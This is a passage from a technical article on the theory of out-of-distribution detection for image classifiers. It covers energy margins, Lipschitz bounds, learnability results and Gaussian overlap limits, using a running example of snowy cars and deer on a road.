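| −1 | +2 | +7 | +1 |
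| −2.5 | +0.5 | +5.5 | −0.5 |
| −5 | −2 | +3 | −3 |
| −10 | −7 | −2 | −8 |

At η = −2.5, the detector must accept the deer at distance 1 but can still reject the snowy car. At η = −5, it must accept the snowy car but can still reject the deer at distance 4. At η = −10, it must accept that deer too.

Dividing the range by L gives δ ≤ |η|/L < r. A suitable margin therefore exists exactly when the shifted data lie closer to the ID data than the outliers do.

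When r = 1, no guarantee is possible, but a network can still succeed because L is only its greatest steepness over all directions. Snow may change the features in one direction and a deer in another, and the network could be nearly flat along the first and steep along the second. With η = −1.5, such a network could reject the deer at distance 1 and accept the snowy car at distance 1.5. However, the training objective does not favour this network over one that rejects both, because no training labels distinguish snow from deer.

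The bound guarantees only that a shifted input, such as a snowy car, has energy no higher than η + Lδ. Its energy can therefore be above η, and the gap between η and zero leaves room for this. In *Temp-SCONE*, which extends SCONE to data that change over time and keeps both the boundary at zero and the margin η, Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead describe the margin as pulling shifted inputs below η along with the ID data. If conditions drift further from the training data, δ grows and a fixed η may no longer be enough to keep shifted inputs below zero. This may partly explain why SCONE lost much of its performance on moving to a new domain in their experiments.

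### What correct labels require

Acceptance says nothing about the label. Between a sunny car and a snowy one, the logit for "car" can fall by almost Lδ while the logit for "truck" rises by almost Lδ. The classifier is certain to keep the right label if, on ID data, the correct logit exceeds every other logit by more than

2Lδ

Satisfying η does not guarantee this class margin. With L = 2 and δ = 1.5, the gap has to be above 6. The sunny car from the earlier example, with logits (6, 1, 0) for car, truck and bicycle, satisfies η = −5, but its gap is only 5. A snowy neighbour could have logits (3.1, 3.9, 0) and an energy of −4.29. The detector would accept it and the classifier would call it a truck, which may be worse than a rejection because the driver gets no warning.

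Brau and colleagues require a smaller gap but make a stronger assumption. If L bounds the Euclidean change in the whole vector of logits, a gap of √2 · Lδ is enough. In the example that is 4.24, so the car with a gap of 5 would be safe. They recommend training with a hinge penalty on gaps that are too small, in a network whose design keeps L fixed. Combining such a penalty with the energy limit would address both acceptance and labels.

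The class margin is also possible only if training examples of different classes are far enough apart. Suppose a sunny car and a sunny truck each have a gap above 2Lδ in favour of their own class. The difference between the two logits must then change by more than 4Lδ between them. Since each logit is L-Lipschitz, the difference can change by at most 2L per unit of distance, so the vehicles must be more than 2δ apart. If they were closer, a snowy vehicle halfway between them would lie within δ of both, and no rule based on distance could classify it with certainty.

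If these distance requirements hold, a suitable classifier exists. One such classifier sets the logit of each class to c − L · (distance to the nearest ID input of that class). With L = 2 and c = 5, a sunny car has a logit of 5 for "car" and an energy of about −5. If the classes are 4 apart, a snowy car within 1.5 of the sunny car has a logit of at least 2 for "car" and at most 0 for the other classes, so it gets the right label and its energy is below zero. For a deer 4 away from the nearest ID input, all three logits are at most −3 and the energy is at least 3 − log 3, or 1.9, so the detector rejects it. This construction does not show whether gradient training finds a similar function.

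### Older results on margins and distance

The distance-based classifier above is a nearest-neighbour rule with a cut-off, and its relation to margins has been known for two decades. von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, wanted a notion of margin for objects such as strings, where a distance is available but straight lines and planes are not. They label the two classes +1 and −1 and look for the function f with the smallest Lipschitz constant that satisfies

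y · f(x) ≥ 1 for every training point x with label y

They prove that the resulting margin is 1/L. It has a direct meaning in the original space. If s is a point on the boundary, where f(s) = 0, and x is a training point, then

1 ≤ |f(x) − f(s)| ≤ L · distance(x, s)

so every training point is at least 1/L from the boundary. Replacing 1 with |η| and f with the energy gives the distance |η|/L from the two-distance condition. The repaired result is in this sense an old one applied to a detector.

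Von Luxburg and Bousquet fix the gap in the score and minimise L, which pushes the boundary as far from the data as possible. SCONE also fixes the gap in the score, at |η|, but its objective does not control L, so L depends on side effects of training.

Since f must change by at least 2 between the classes, L is at least 2 divided by the distance between them. Von Luxburg and Bousquet also show that this minimum can be reached, and that one function that reaches it has the same boundary as the nearest-neighbour classifier. A similar lower bound applies to a detector that rejects a deer at distance r. If every sunny car has energy below −10 and the deer has energy above zero, L is more than 10/r. For any ID input and outlier that meet the two limits Liu and colleagues put on CIFAR-10 energies, −23 and −5, L would be at least 18/r. A more negative η therefore raises L unless the network no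 longer rejects the deer.

*Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2013) shows that a steep function also has a weaker guarantee on new data. If one point has a score of at least γ and another a score of at most −γ, they lie at least 2γ/L apart. A bounded region can hold only a limited number of points with that spacing, which caps the number of points on which functions with constant L can produce every possible pattern of scores. The cap grows as L/γ raised to the power of the data's dimension. In ten dimensions, doubling L multiplies the cap by about a thousand, and the paper's bound on the error for new data grows with the cap. Proposition 3.1 assumes that the limits hold for every ID input that has a shifted neighbour, but a steep network may meet them on the training set and not on new photographs taken in the same sunshine.

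In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) built a detector in which the margin and the distances do match. Their network has L = 1 by construction. They generate artificial outliers and, in their theory, leave a gap of 2ε between these and the data. The loss penalises scores below ε on the data and above −ε on the outliers. A function with slope 1 can just avoid both penalties if its boundary lies halfway across the gap. In the terms used above, |η| = ε and r = 2ε, and the detector accepts anything within ε of the data. The detector does not distinguish between classes, and it measures distances between raw inputs rather than features, so it does not show how well the approach would work for snowy cars.

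### From the condition to a real network

Using the two-distance condition requires L, δ and r. If the features are fixed and the last layer is linear, L is easy to obtain, because each logit's Lipschitz constant is the length of its weight vector. For a whole network, from pixels to logits, an engineer can multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants, but Brau and colleagues warn that the product is usually far too high. They also note that attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. A margin calculated from too high a constant would be so wide that it let in most outliers, and without a finite constant there would be no margin.

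L and δ are not meaningful separately because both depend on the scale of the features. Dividing the features by ten and multiplying the last layer's weights by ten leaves every logit unchanged, but L grows tenfold and δ shrinks to a tenth, so their product stays the same. For artificial corruptions, an engineer can estimate δ from the distance between each clean image and its corrupted copy, but images of real snow have no matching clean copies. Bai and colleagues support their assumption of nearness with a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map of the features in which the noisy images lie close to the clean ones. Such maps keep neighbours together but distort distances, so the plot makes the assumption plausible but does not measure δ.

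The distance r also depends on the features, and it can be small even for outliers that look nothing like the training data. Yang and colleagues studied classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Training kept the feature directions that separate the classes and suppressed most of the others, including those that would have revealed a different kind of image. FPR95 could exceed 50% even when the outliers showed completely different subjects. They prove that when outliers land close to ID data in the remaining directions, the two groups must have similar energies. This agrees with the condition |η| < Lr, in which a small r forces |η| to be small for a fixed L. The same compression probably brings snowy cars closer to sunny ones, since weather does not help separate cars from trucks. It would then shrink both δ and r, and only which of the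 two is smaller would matter.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice because α permits exceptions. With α = 5%, one sunny photograph in twenty may have energy above η, and a snowy car whose only close neighbours are among these has no guarantee. The exceptions are likely to be the sunny photographs most similar to the snowy ones, because the objective conflicts most with the limit there. If most snowy cars are close only to these photographs, most have no guarantee, even though the exceptions make up just 5% of the sunny photographs.

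The guarantee applies to a boundary at zero, but FPR95 depends on a different threshold. If at least 95% of the ID test data has energy below η, that threshold is no higher than η. A company that trained with a margin and deployed this threshold would then reject any snowy cars with energy between η and zero, which the boundary used in training accepts. Any benefit of the margin to the cars' labels would remain, but to accept the cars, the company would have to leave the threshold at zero, or at least no lower than η + Lδ.

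## How much separation outlier detection needs

A suitable margin exists only if the outliers lie far enough from the training data. If they lie too close, detection may be impossible, even when the model doesn't need to generalise to shifted data such as images of snowy cars. Several theorems describe how much separation a detector needs. Most assume that the detector learns from ID data alone, without the wild data that WOODS and SCONE use.

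### Two kinds of learnability

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study an algorithm that can draw as many ID samples as it likes but never sees an outlier. It returns a detector, which then has to mark a mixture of ID data and outliers. If π is the share of outliers in the mixture, the detector's risk is the share of inputs that it marks wrongly:

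risk = (1 − π) · (share of ID data rejected) + π · (share of outliers accepted)

Garov and Chaudhuri write α for this share, but WOODS and SCONE already use α for the permitted share of exceptions.

The two distributions are unknown, but they come from a known set of possible pairs, such as all pairs at least some distance apart. Detection is learnable if an algorithm can, for every pair in the set, bring its risk within any chosen tolerance ε of the best achievable risk, with any chosen probability below 1.

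Under uniform learnability, the engineer can calculate in advance a sample size that is enough for every possible pair. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm always stops with a good detector, but the number of samples it needs depends on the distribution and may have no upper limit. A company planning to collect 50,000 photographs would prefer uniform learnability, since non-uniform learnability doesn't guarantee in advance that 50,000 will be enough.

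### Disjoint supports are not enough

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where its inputs can occur. If the supports of the ID data and the outliers are disjoint, a detector that accepts exactly the ID support is perfect. But Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no algorithm can reliably find a detector close to this one, even in the non-uniform sense.

Their proof uses points on a line. Suppose the ID data are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the algorithm stops after M samples. They then remove a tiny interval from the ID distribution, move its probability to the point 3, and place all the outliers at a point y inside the removed interval, so the ID and outlier supports are still disjoint. If the interval has length 1/(1000M), then with a probability of at least 99.9%, all M samples miss it and the algorithm returns the same detector as it would have without the change.

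Because the cut could be anywhere, the outliers could be at any point y between 0 and 1. If the algorithm accepts y and the outliers are there, it accepts every outlier. Rejecting most such points to avoid this would also reject most of the ID data.

Suppose that its expected risk is at most λ in every case. The probability that it accepts any given y is then at most about λ/π, so on the evenly spread data it rejects a share of at least 1 − λ/π. This alone gives a risk of (1 − π)(1 − λ/π), which must also be at most λ. Rearranging gives

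λ ≥ π(1 − π)

With 10% outliers the floor is 9%, and a detector that accepts everything has a risk of 10%.

Even that difference disappears if we also count the ID data that the algorithm rejects in the cases with a cut, which the published argument leaves out. If the detector accepts an average share a of the points between 0 and 1, its risk averaged over all positions of y is about πa + (1 − π)(1 − a). This is never below the smaller of π and 1 − π. An engineer can achieve that risk without any ID samples, by accepting everything or rejecting everything, so in the worst case the samples do not reduce the risk.

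Detection is difficult because disjoint supports can be arbitrarily close together, and a finite sample does not show what lies between its points. Fang, Li and colleagues had already proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) that detection can fail when ID data and outliers overlap, and in some cases when they do not. Their results for separate distributions depend on restricting the detectors that the algorithm can choose from, whereas Garov and Chaudhuri allow it any detector.

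Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove a conjecture from the 2022 version of that work that detection is learnable if the available detectors form a class simple enough for ordinary supervised learning and include a good one for every case. The counterexample is the class of detectors that accept everything except a single point. This class is about as simple as a class can be, but the argument above shows that detection is not learnable with it.

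### A gap of known size

The outcome changes if the engineer knows a distance τ such that every outlier is more than τ away from every ID input. (This τ is unrelated to the limit on classification loss in WOODS.) Garov and Chaudhuri's rule accepts an input if it lies within τ of at least one training sample. The accepted region is a union of balls of radius τ, one around each sample.

No outlier can lie in this region, because each ball is centred on an ID input and, by assumption, no outlier lies within τ of an ID input. This holds for any number of samples and any distribution of outliers. The only possible error is to reject ID inputs that no ball covers yet. The algorithm can estimate that error from fresh ID samples and keep drawing more until the error is small enough. Detection is therefore non-uniformly learnable for any known gap, however small.

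The rule comes from a more general principle, which is to accept every input that could not be an outlier under any possible pair consistent with the samples. This makes the accepted region as large as it can safely be. When there is a gap, detection therefore gives no reason to draw the boundary tightly around the training data.

This also helps with the snowy cars. Suppose each one lies within δ of some sunny car, where δ is less than τ. If the training set includes a photograph within τ − δ of that sunny car, the snowy car lies within τ of the photograph, so Garov and Chaudhuri's detector would accept it without any training on snow. They do not consider shifted inputs themselves.

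They prove that when the supports are disjoint, an engineer can train a detector and a classifier separately, each to within half the permitted error, and combine them. The guarantee covers labels on ID data but not on shifted data.

It is less clear how often such a gap exists. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the outliers clearly differ from the ID images in both label and style. A deer on the same sunny road as the cars differs only in label. Garov and Chaudhuri give ImageNet and ImageNet-O as an example of separated data, which is an odd choice because ImageNet-O was built from pictures that a standard classifier confidently mistook for ImageNet classes. The engineer also has to know τ. An overestimate may let in outliers, while an underestimate is safe but requires more samples.

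### The cost in high dimensions

A known gap does not make detection uniformly learnable, because ID data can be spread over more places than any fixed number of samples can reach. Suppose there are 3,000 places, each 2τ from the next, with ID data in 2,000 and outliers in the other 1,000. After 1,000 samples, at least half of the ID places remain unseen, and nothing distinguishes them from the places with outliers. A detector that rejects every unseen place rejects at least half the ID data, while one that accepts them all accepts every outlier. Garov and Chaudhuri show that for any fixed number of samples, the worst-case risk is at least the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2. With 10% outliers, this lower bound is again 10%.

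Uniform learning becomes possible if the engineer also knows a limit R on the width of the ID support. The proof divides a region that contains the support into small cubes with sides of length τ/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. The diagonal of such a cube is τ, so a single sample anywhere in a cube is enough for the detector to accept the whole cube. The number of cubes is about

M = (2√n · R/τ)ⁿ

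Call a cube important if it holds at least a share ε/M of the ID data. The other cubes together hold less than ε, so the detector can afford to miss them. The probability that N samples all miss a given important cube is at most exp(−εN/M), and the probability that they miss at least one is at most M times that. To keep this below a chosen failure probability q, the engineer needs

N = (M/ε) · log(M/q)

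(The published formula has ε in place of q, which gives a failure probability of ε instead of one the engineer can choose.)

The number M grows very quickly with the dimension. The cubes are only a device of the proof, and a more careful division would need fewer, but the growth is real. If the ID data fill a ball of width R, comparing volumes shows that at least (R/2τ)ⁿ balls of radius τ are needed to cover it. For a region ten times as wide as the gap, the counts are:

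| Dimensions | Balls needed, at least | Cubes in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 800 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 10²³⁰ |

Doubling the gap divides both counts by 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 in ten dimensions. Any known gap is enough in principle, but its size relative to the spread of the data therefore determines whether the ball rule is practical.

Accepting snowy cars requires more training photographs, because they must be dense at the scale of τ − δ instead of τ. If δ is half of τ, the cubes must be half as wide, so in ten dimensions there are 1,024 times as many.

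Real features rarely vary equally in every direction, and the separation that detection needs depends mainly on the number of directions in which the data vary substantially. The compression of features that Yang and colleagues found would reduce that number, but it can also shrink the gap between the training data and the outliers.

### Smoothness or shape instead of a gap

Garov and Chaudhuri show that no gap is needed if the supports are disjoint and the densities are smooth. They assume Hölder continuity, which means that a density changes by at most C · d^γ over a distance d, where the engineer knows the constants C and γ. When γ = 1, this is the Lipschitz condition.

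Suppose the outliers have such a density. The density is zero at every ID input, so at a distance t from an ID input it is at most C · t^γ. If the detector accepts regions of width t around the samples, with total volume V, the share of outliers it accepts is at most C · t^γ · V. The engineer makes t small enough to keep this bound within the tolerance.

If the ID density is the smooth one, it must fall to zero towards the outliers, so few ID inputs lie close to them. In this case the algorithm divides the space into small cubes and accepts those that contain enough samples. In both cases detection is non-uniformly learnable, and it is uniformly learnable if the engineer also knows a limit on the width of the ID support.

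Assuming a smooth outlier density requires more cubes as the tolerance shrinks, whereas assuming a gap does not. With smoothness and γ = 1, halving the tolerance halves t, which multiplies the number of cubes by 1,024 in ten dimensions. The smoothness assumption also covers fewer cases than it appears to. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that common distributions such as the Gaussian are smooth enough, but a Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so its support cannot be disjoint from that of any outliers.

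It can also help if the ID support is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The algorithm can then accept the smallest convex region around the samples, which cannot contain any outliers. In two or more dimensions, convexity alone is not enough, because this region can miss most of the ID data. For example, if nearly all the data lie on a circle, a polygon with its corners on the circle covers almost none of them. If the ID data also have a density, so that no probability sits on the edge of the support, detection is non-uniformly learnable, though still not uniformly.

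The convex rule leaves no room around the samples, so it rejects a snowy car just outside the region they span, even if the nearest deer is far away. A detector can therefore be arbitrarily close to perfect on ID data and outliers and still reject every shifted input. The ball rule accepts nearby shifted inputs only because it uses the whole gap.

### Gaussian classes

With Gaussian classes there is always some overlap, so separation becomes a matter of degree. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume that each ID class is a Gaussian cloud around its own centre and that the outliers form another cloud with the same spread. They measure Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the data vary in it. Their score for an input x is

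S(x) = Σᵢ exp(−½ · dᵢ(x)²)

where dᵢ(x) is the distance from x to the centre of class i. The logarithm of S is minus the energy of a classifier whose logits are −½ · dᵢ(x)². A high score therefore marks an input as familiar.

Let hᵢ be half the distance between the centre of the outliers and the centre of class i. Morteza and Li prove that

average S over outliers ≤ Σᵢ [P(an outlier is at least hᵢ from its own centre) + exp(−½ · hᵢ²)]

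The proof treats each class separately. An outlier that falls at least halfway from its own centre towards the class adds at most 1 to the score, and the first term is the probability of falling that far. An outlier closer to its own centre is still at least hᵢ from the class, so it adds at most exp(−½ · hᵢ²).

For one class in one dimension, the bound is 0.92 when the centres are two standard deviations apart, 0.18 at four and 0.014 at six. Morteza and Li also prove a bound in the other direction: the average score of ID data exceeds that of outliers by at most the sum of the hᵢ, so the difference vanishes as the centres come together. (Their first corollary uses the full distance instead of half of it, and in that form it is false. At two standard deviations it gives a bound of 0.18, but the true average is 0.26.)

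Their simulations used 20,000 ID samples from 10 or 100 Gaussian classes. FPR95 fell as the outliers moved away from the classes. It rose when the number of dimensions increased from 100 to 1,000 at a fixed distance. It also rose with the number of classes, because an outlier then has more class centres it might be near.

If ID inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in each of n dimensions, their squared distance from their class centre averages n and varies by about √(2n). For outliers centred 10 away, the average is n + 100. This difference of 100 compares with a typical variation of 14 in 100 dimensions and 45 in 1,000. To keep outliers equally detectable, their distance has to grow roughly with the fourth root of the dimension, so sixteen times as many dimensions require twice the distance. This requirement is far milder than the ball rule's, because the detector is already given the centre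 and spread of every class.

In practice an engineer has to estimate those quantities, and real features are only approximately Gaussian. Morteza and Li fitted their model to the features of trained classifiers. On CIFAR-100 its average FPR95 was 57%, compared with 74% for the ordinary energy score. On CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than the energy score, at 37% compared with 33%.

The theorem also bounds average scores, not error rates. Two groups can have different averages even when many of their members have similar scores. *DAVIS* (2026), which proposes a detector based on summary statistics of a network's activations, also defines separation as a difference in averages, between a statistic's average ID value and its average outlier value. It includes a proof that, under its assumptions, adding the standard deviation of the activations to their mean cannot reduce this difference. But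 the difference, like η, depends on the scale of the score.

For shifted data, the Gaussian model has the same limitation as the condition with two distances. With a single class, a snowy car and a deer at the same Mahalanobis distance from the centre get the same score. The theorem also assumes that the detector already has the right score, so it does not guarantee that training on wild data would find that score.

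### A margin for new ID data

A detector must separate outliers from ID inputs and also accept ID inputs that were not in its training set. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, address this with the one-class support vector machine. This method fits a simple region that contains most of the data, and the engineer chooses in advance the share ν of the data that may fall outside. It maps each input to features and learns a weight vector w and a threshold ρ. It accepts an input if the score, which is the inner product of w and the features, is at least ρ.

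The guarantee for new data applies to a slightly larger region, where the score is at least ρ − γ for some positive γ. With high probability over the training sample, the share of new ID data outside this region is below a bound. The bound falls as the training set grows. It rises if many training points have scores far below ρ, and as γ/‖w‖ shrinks, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For γ = 0, the bound gives no guarantee.

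Since ‖w‖ is the Lipschitz constant of the score in feature space, γ/‖w‖ is a distance, like |η|/L in the earlier analysis. The gap between η and zero has a similar effect in SCONE. It lets a new sunny photograph score somewhat worse than the training photographs without falling outside the boundary, so the margin is useful even without snow. The theorem does not apply directly to SCONE, because it assumes a linear score on fixed features, while SCONE's network learns its features.

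The bound does not account for outliers, so a detector that accepts everything would satisfy it. The ball rule is guaranteed never to accept an outlier, but it may reject new ID data. To provide both guarantees, the enlarged region must contain most of the new ID data and end before the outliers begin, which requires a gap.

### What wild data change

Garov and Chaudhuri restrict their results to training without information about outliers, so their impossibility proof does not apply to WOODS or SCONE. Their proof places all the outliers at one point y. If 100 of 1,000 wild inputs were copies of y, an algorithm that compared the wild inputs with the ID samples would detect the cluster, even though the gap around y is tiny. Blanchard and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this, because it requires no gap between ID data and outliers.

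But a detector can learn from wild data only about the kinds of outlier they contain. If the wild photographs include deer but no horses, and a horse appears on the road a month later, the detector has not been trained on horses and the guarantee from the mixture does not cover them. For new kinds of outlier, the detector again depends on a gap or a similar assumption.

Wild data also do not identify which unfamiliar inputs are snowy cars. A known gap would settle this for the inputs nearest the training photographs. An engineer could have the detector accept everything within τ of a training photograph and use the wild data only to place the boundary beyond that distance. The detector would then not learn to reject snowy cars within that distance, whatever share of the wild data they made up, but it could still learn to reject those further than τ from every training photograph.

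## What a margin cannot do when the distributions overlap

No gap separates ID data from semantic outliers if some inputs from the two look the same. In thick fog, a small brown blur may be a cyclist (ID) or a deer (an outlier). If both can produce the same image, no detector can accept all the blurred cyclists and reject all the blurred deer, however much data it learns from. It can reject fewer cyclists only by accepting more deer.

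### The best possible detector

Write h_in(x) and h_out(x) for the densities of ID data and outliers at an input x. A detector that accepts x also accepts the outliers there, and one that rejects x also rejects the ID data there. At best it makes the smaller of the two errors. Adding these up over all inputs gives

share of ID data rejected + share of outliers accepted ≥ ∫ min(h_in(x), h_out(x)) dx

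The right-hand side measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is zero when their supports are disjoint and one when they are identical.

The best detector ranks inputs by the ratio h_in(x)/h_out(x). This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Blanchard and colleagues applied to wild data. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, express the same ranking as the probability that an input is ID. If a share π of all inputs are outliers, this probability is

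q(x) = (1 − π) · h_in(x) / [(1 − π) · h_in(x) + π · h_out(x)]

Since q rises whenever the ratio rises, q and the ratio rank all inputs in the same order. Bitterwolf and colleagues also prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Two such scores also have the same FPR95, so stretching or shifting all the energies changes neither measurement.

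Suppose the detector receives a single number x. ID data and outliers follow Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 and at d > 0 respectively. The ratio of the ID density to the outlier density is then exp(d²/2 − d·x), which falls as x rises, so the best detector accepts everything below some threshold. A threshold of 1.645 accepts 95% of the ID data. It also accepts a share Φ(1.645 − d) of the outliers, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

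| Distance d | Lowest possible FPR95 | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 0.76 | 62% |
| 2 | 36% | 0.92 | 32% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.98 | 13% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.998 | 5% |

These limits hold for every detector that sees only x, whatever margin its training used.

Reaching them requires information about the outliers as well as the ID data. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the case d = 2. A score equal to the exact density of the ID data rejects inputs far from 0 on both sides, although all the outliers that matter are on the right. Its FPR95 is 48%, compared with 36% for the ratio. They also point out that a wrong model of the ID data, with its centre moved far to the left, detects these outliers better than the correct one. The wrong model's density falls steadily from left to right, so it ranks the inputs in the same order as the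 ratio. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain more generally that the exact density can do badly because ranking by it is equivalent to telling ID data from uniform noise, which real outliers seldom resemble.

### Two margins, one ranking

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that where ID data and outliers overlap, the two limits of energy-bounded learning, m_in and m_out, only set the scale of the energy and do not force the two groups apart.

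Consider a single input x, and let q be the probability that it is ID. The training loss gives equal weight to the average over ID data and the average over outliers, so here q is calculated as if half of all inputs were outliers. The expected energy penalty at x is

q · max(0, E − m_in)² + (1 − q) · max(0, m_out − E)²

If E is below m_in, the first term is zero and raising E reduces the second. If E is above m_out, the second term is zero and lowering E reduces the first. The best energy therefore lies between the two limits, where both terms are active. Setting the derivative to zero gives

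2q · (E − m_in) − 2(1 − q) · (m_out − E) = 0

and therefore

E = q · m_in + (1 − q) · m_out

Where the distributions overlap, the best energy for an input is a weighted average of the two limits, m_in and m_out. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, an input that is equally likely to be ID or an outlier has a best energy of −14. The classification loss doesn't change this, because it doesn't constrain the level of the energy.

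For the Gaussian example with d = 2, the optimal energies under two different pairs of limits are:

| x | q | Energy with limits −23 and −5 | Energy with limits −50 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | −20.9 | −44.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −14.0 | −25.0 |
| 1.645 | 0.22 | −8.9 | −10.8 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −7.1 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −5.3 | −0.9 |

The second pair increases the distance between the limits from 18 to 50 but leaves the order of the inputs unchanged. The threshold that accepts 95% of the ID data is −8.9 in one case and −10.8 in the other. Both thresholds correspond to x = 1.645 and accept 36% of the outliers.

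If q is one, any energy at or below m_in is optimal, and if q is zero, any energy at or above m_out is optimal. An empty band between the limits is therefore optimal only when the ID data and the outliers do not overlap, because the optimal energies for inputs in the overlap lie in the band.

The theorem describes the best possible solution given unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. In real training the limits can still matter, as Liu and colleagues found when they set m_in too low. But the experiments of Bitterwolf and colleagues broadly agree with the theorem. They trained several detectors on CIFAR-10, with photographs from OpenImages as outliers. Over seven other collections, energy-bounded learning had an average FPR95 of 18.6%, compared with 19.6% for a plain two-way classifier that learned to tell ID data from outliers with no margin.

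These averages cover large differences between test sets. Energy-bounded learning had an FPR95 of 0% on classroom photographs and 10% on house numbers, but 66% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10. Not all of the 66% is due to unavoidable overlap, because the figure was 30% when the training outliers came instead from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. The theorem guarantees the best ranking only against the outliers used in training, and a detector can separate those almost perfectly and still do badly on others. One two-way classifier, trained separately from the network that assigns the classes, accepted none of the OpenImages test photographs but 84% of those from CIFAR-100.

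### What SCONE does in the overlap

SCONE allows at most a share α of the ID data to have energy at or above η. Where sunny cars and deer look the same, the network cannot give them different energies, so it has to accept both or reject both. The limit α restricts how many sunny cars it can reject.

In the Gaussian example with d = 2, suppose that the wild data contain only ID data and outliers and that α is 5%. The best solution gives every input above 1.645 an energy above zero, which rejects the ID inputs that are most like outliers. Every other input gets an energy below η, including the 36% of outliers that lie below 1.645. Changing η does not change which inputs the detector accepts, so a wider margin only pushes those outliers further inside the boundary.

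That assumes that the energy can jump from η to above zero at a single point. In a real network, the energy rises gradually. If it can change by at most L per unit of x and equals η at 1.645, it reaches zero at least |η|/L further on. This distance is the margin measured in x, as in the condition with two distances.

| Width of the strip, \|η\|/L | ID data accepted at zero | Outliers accepted at zero | FPR95 |
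|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 98.4% | 56% | 36% |
| 1 | 99.6% | 74% | 36% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 95% | 36% |

With the boundary at zero, a wider margin makes the detector accept more outliers. FPR95 does not reflect this because it is measured here with the threshold at η instead of zero. A company that reported FPR95 but deployed the detector with its boundary at zero could therefore accept far more deer than it expected.

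The parameter α controls the trade-off within the overlap. Raising it from 5% to 16% lets the network reject every input above 1, and with no margin the share of outliers accepted falls from 36% to 16%. Bai and colleagues introduced α as a tolerance for exceptions, but when distributions overlap it determines how many familiar inputs the company rejects to keep outliers out. If the wild data also contain snowy cars, the network may use some of this allowance to reject those cars instead of the deer.

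### What "not learnable" means

The Gaussian limits apply even to an engineer who knows both distributions exactly. Fang and colleagues prove that overlap creates a further problem for an algorithm that learns from labelled ID data alone.

Fang and colleagues, like Garov and Chaudhuri, define learnability by comparing the algorithm's risk with the lowest achievable risk. But Fang and colleagues also assume that the share of outliers, π, is unknown and could have any value in [0, 1). Since the algorithm is trained only on ID data, which contain no information about π, the same detector must come close to the lowest achievable risk for every π.

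This leads to a necessary condition. A detector that is close to the best for π near zero must have almost the lowest possible risk on ID data. To be close to the best for π near one, it must have almost the lowest possible risk on outliers. If the same detector can do both, then for every π

lowest risk on the mixture = (1 − π) · lowest risk on ID data + π · lowest risk on outliers

Suppose the available detectors include one that accepts and correctly classifies all ID data, and another that rejects everything. The first has no risk on ID data and the second has none on outliers, so the right-hand side is zero. If ID data and outliers overlap, every detector makes some errors on the mixture, so the left-hand side is above zero. The two sides are then unequal, so the condition fails and detection is not learnable.

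In the Gaussian example with d = 2, if 10% of inputs are outliers (π = 10%), the best threshold is 2.10 and the risk is 7.0%. If half are outliers, the best threshold is 1 and the risk is 15.9%. An algorithm that always chooses a threshold of 1 has a risk of 15.9% whatever π is. At π = 10%, this is 8.9 percentage points above the best, and more ID data will not reduce the difference. Even an algorithm given both distributions exactly could have this excess risk, because it would still lack the value of π.

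Detection is "not learnable" when no algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best achievable result in every case that the definition allows. A detector may still do better than chance. By Fang and colleagues' general theorem, if every pair of distributions is possible, detection is not learnable with any collection of detectors that contains at least two different rules for accepting and rejecting inputs.

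They prove a similar theorem for AUROC, which does not depend on π. The obstacle there is that the algorithm does not know where the outliers are. Suppose the ID data are centred at 0 and the outliers could be centred at either 2 or −2. Ranking inputs from left to right gives an AUROC of 0.92 in the first case but only 0.08 in the second. Ranking them by distance from 0 gives 0.86 in both cases, below the 0.92 that the best ranking gives in each. The algorithm cannot tell which ranking to use from the ID data, because they look the same in both cases.

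Garov and Chaudhuri's definition is easier to satisfy because it fixes π and lets the algorithm know it. In the example with d = 2 and π = 10%, an algorithm designed for this pair of distributions can choose the threshold of 2.10. Its risk is still 7.0%, but this counts as complete success because the definition compares the risk with the lowest achievable risk instead of with zero. Fang and colleagues make the same comparison but require one detector to work for every π, which removes most of the benefit. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that knowing π makes no difference when perfect detection is possible, so the two definitions give different results only when some error is unavoidable.

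A large enough sample of wild data would show whether the outliers lie at 2 or at −2, which would remove the obstacle in the AUROC example. It would not lower the FPR95 of 36%, because that limit comes from the overlap between the two distributions.

### Overlap in inputs and overlap in features

So far x could be a whole photograph or a single number. The distinction matters for an image classifier, because two photographs that look nothing alike can have the same features. Every score calculated from those features, including the energy, is then the same for both.

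Extracting features from photographs can add overlap between the distributions but can't remove it. Any detector that uses only these features is still a function of the photograph, so the best one can't beat the best detector that uses the whole photograph, and it may do much worse.

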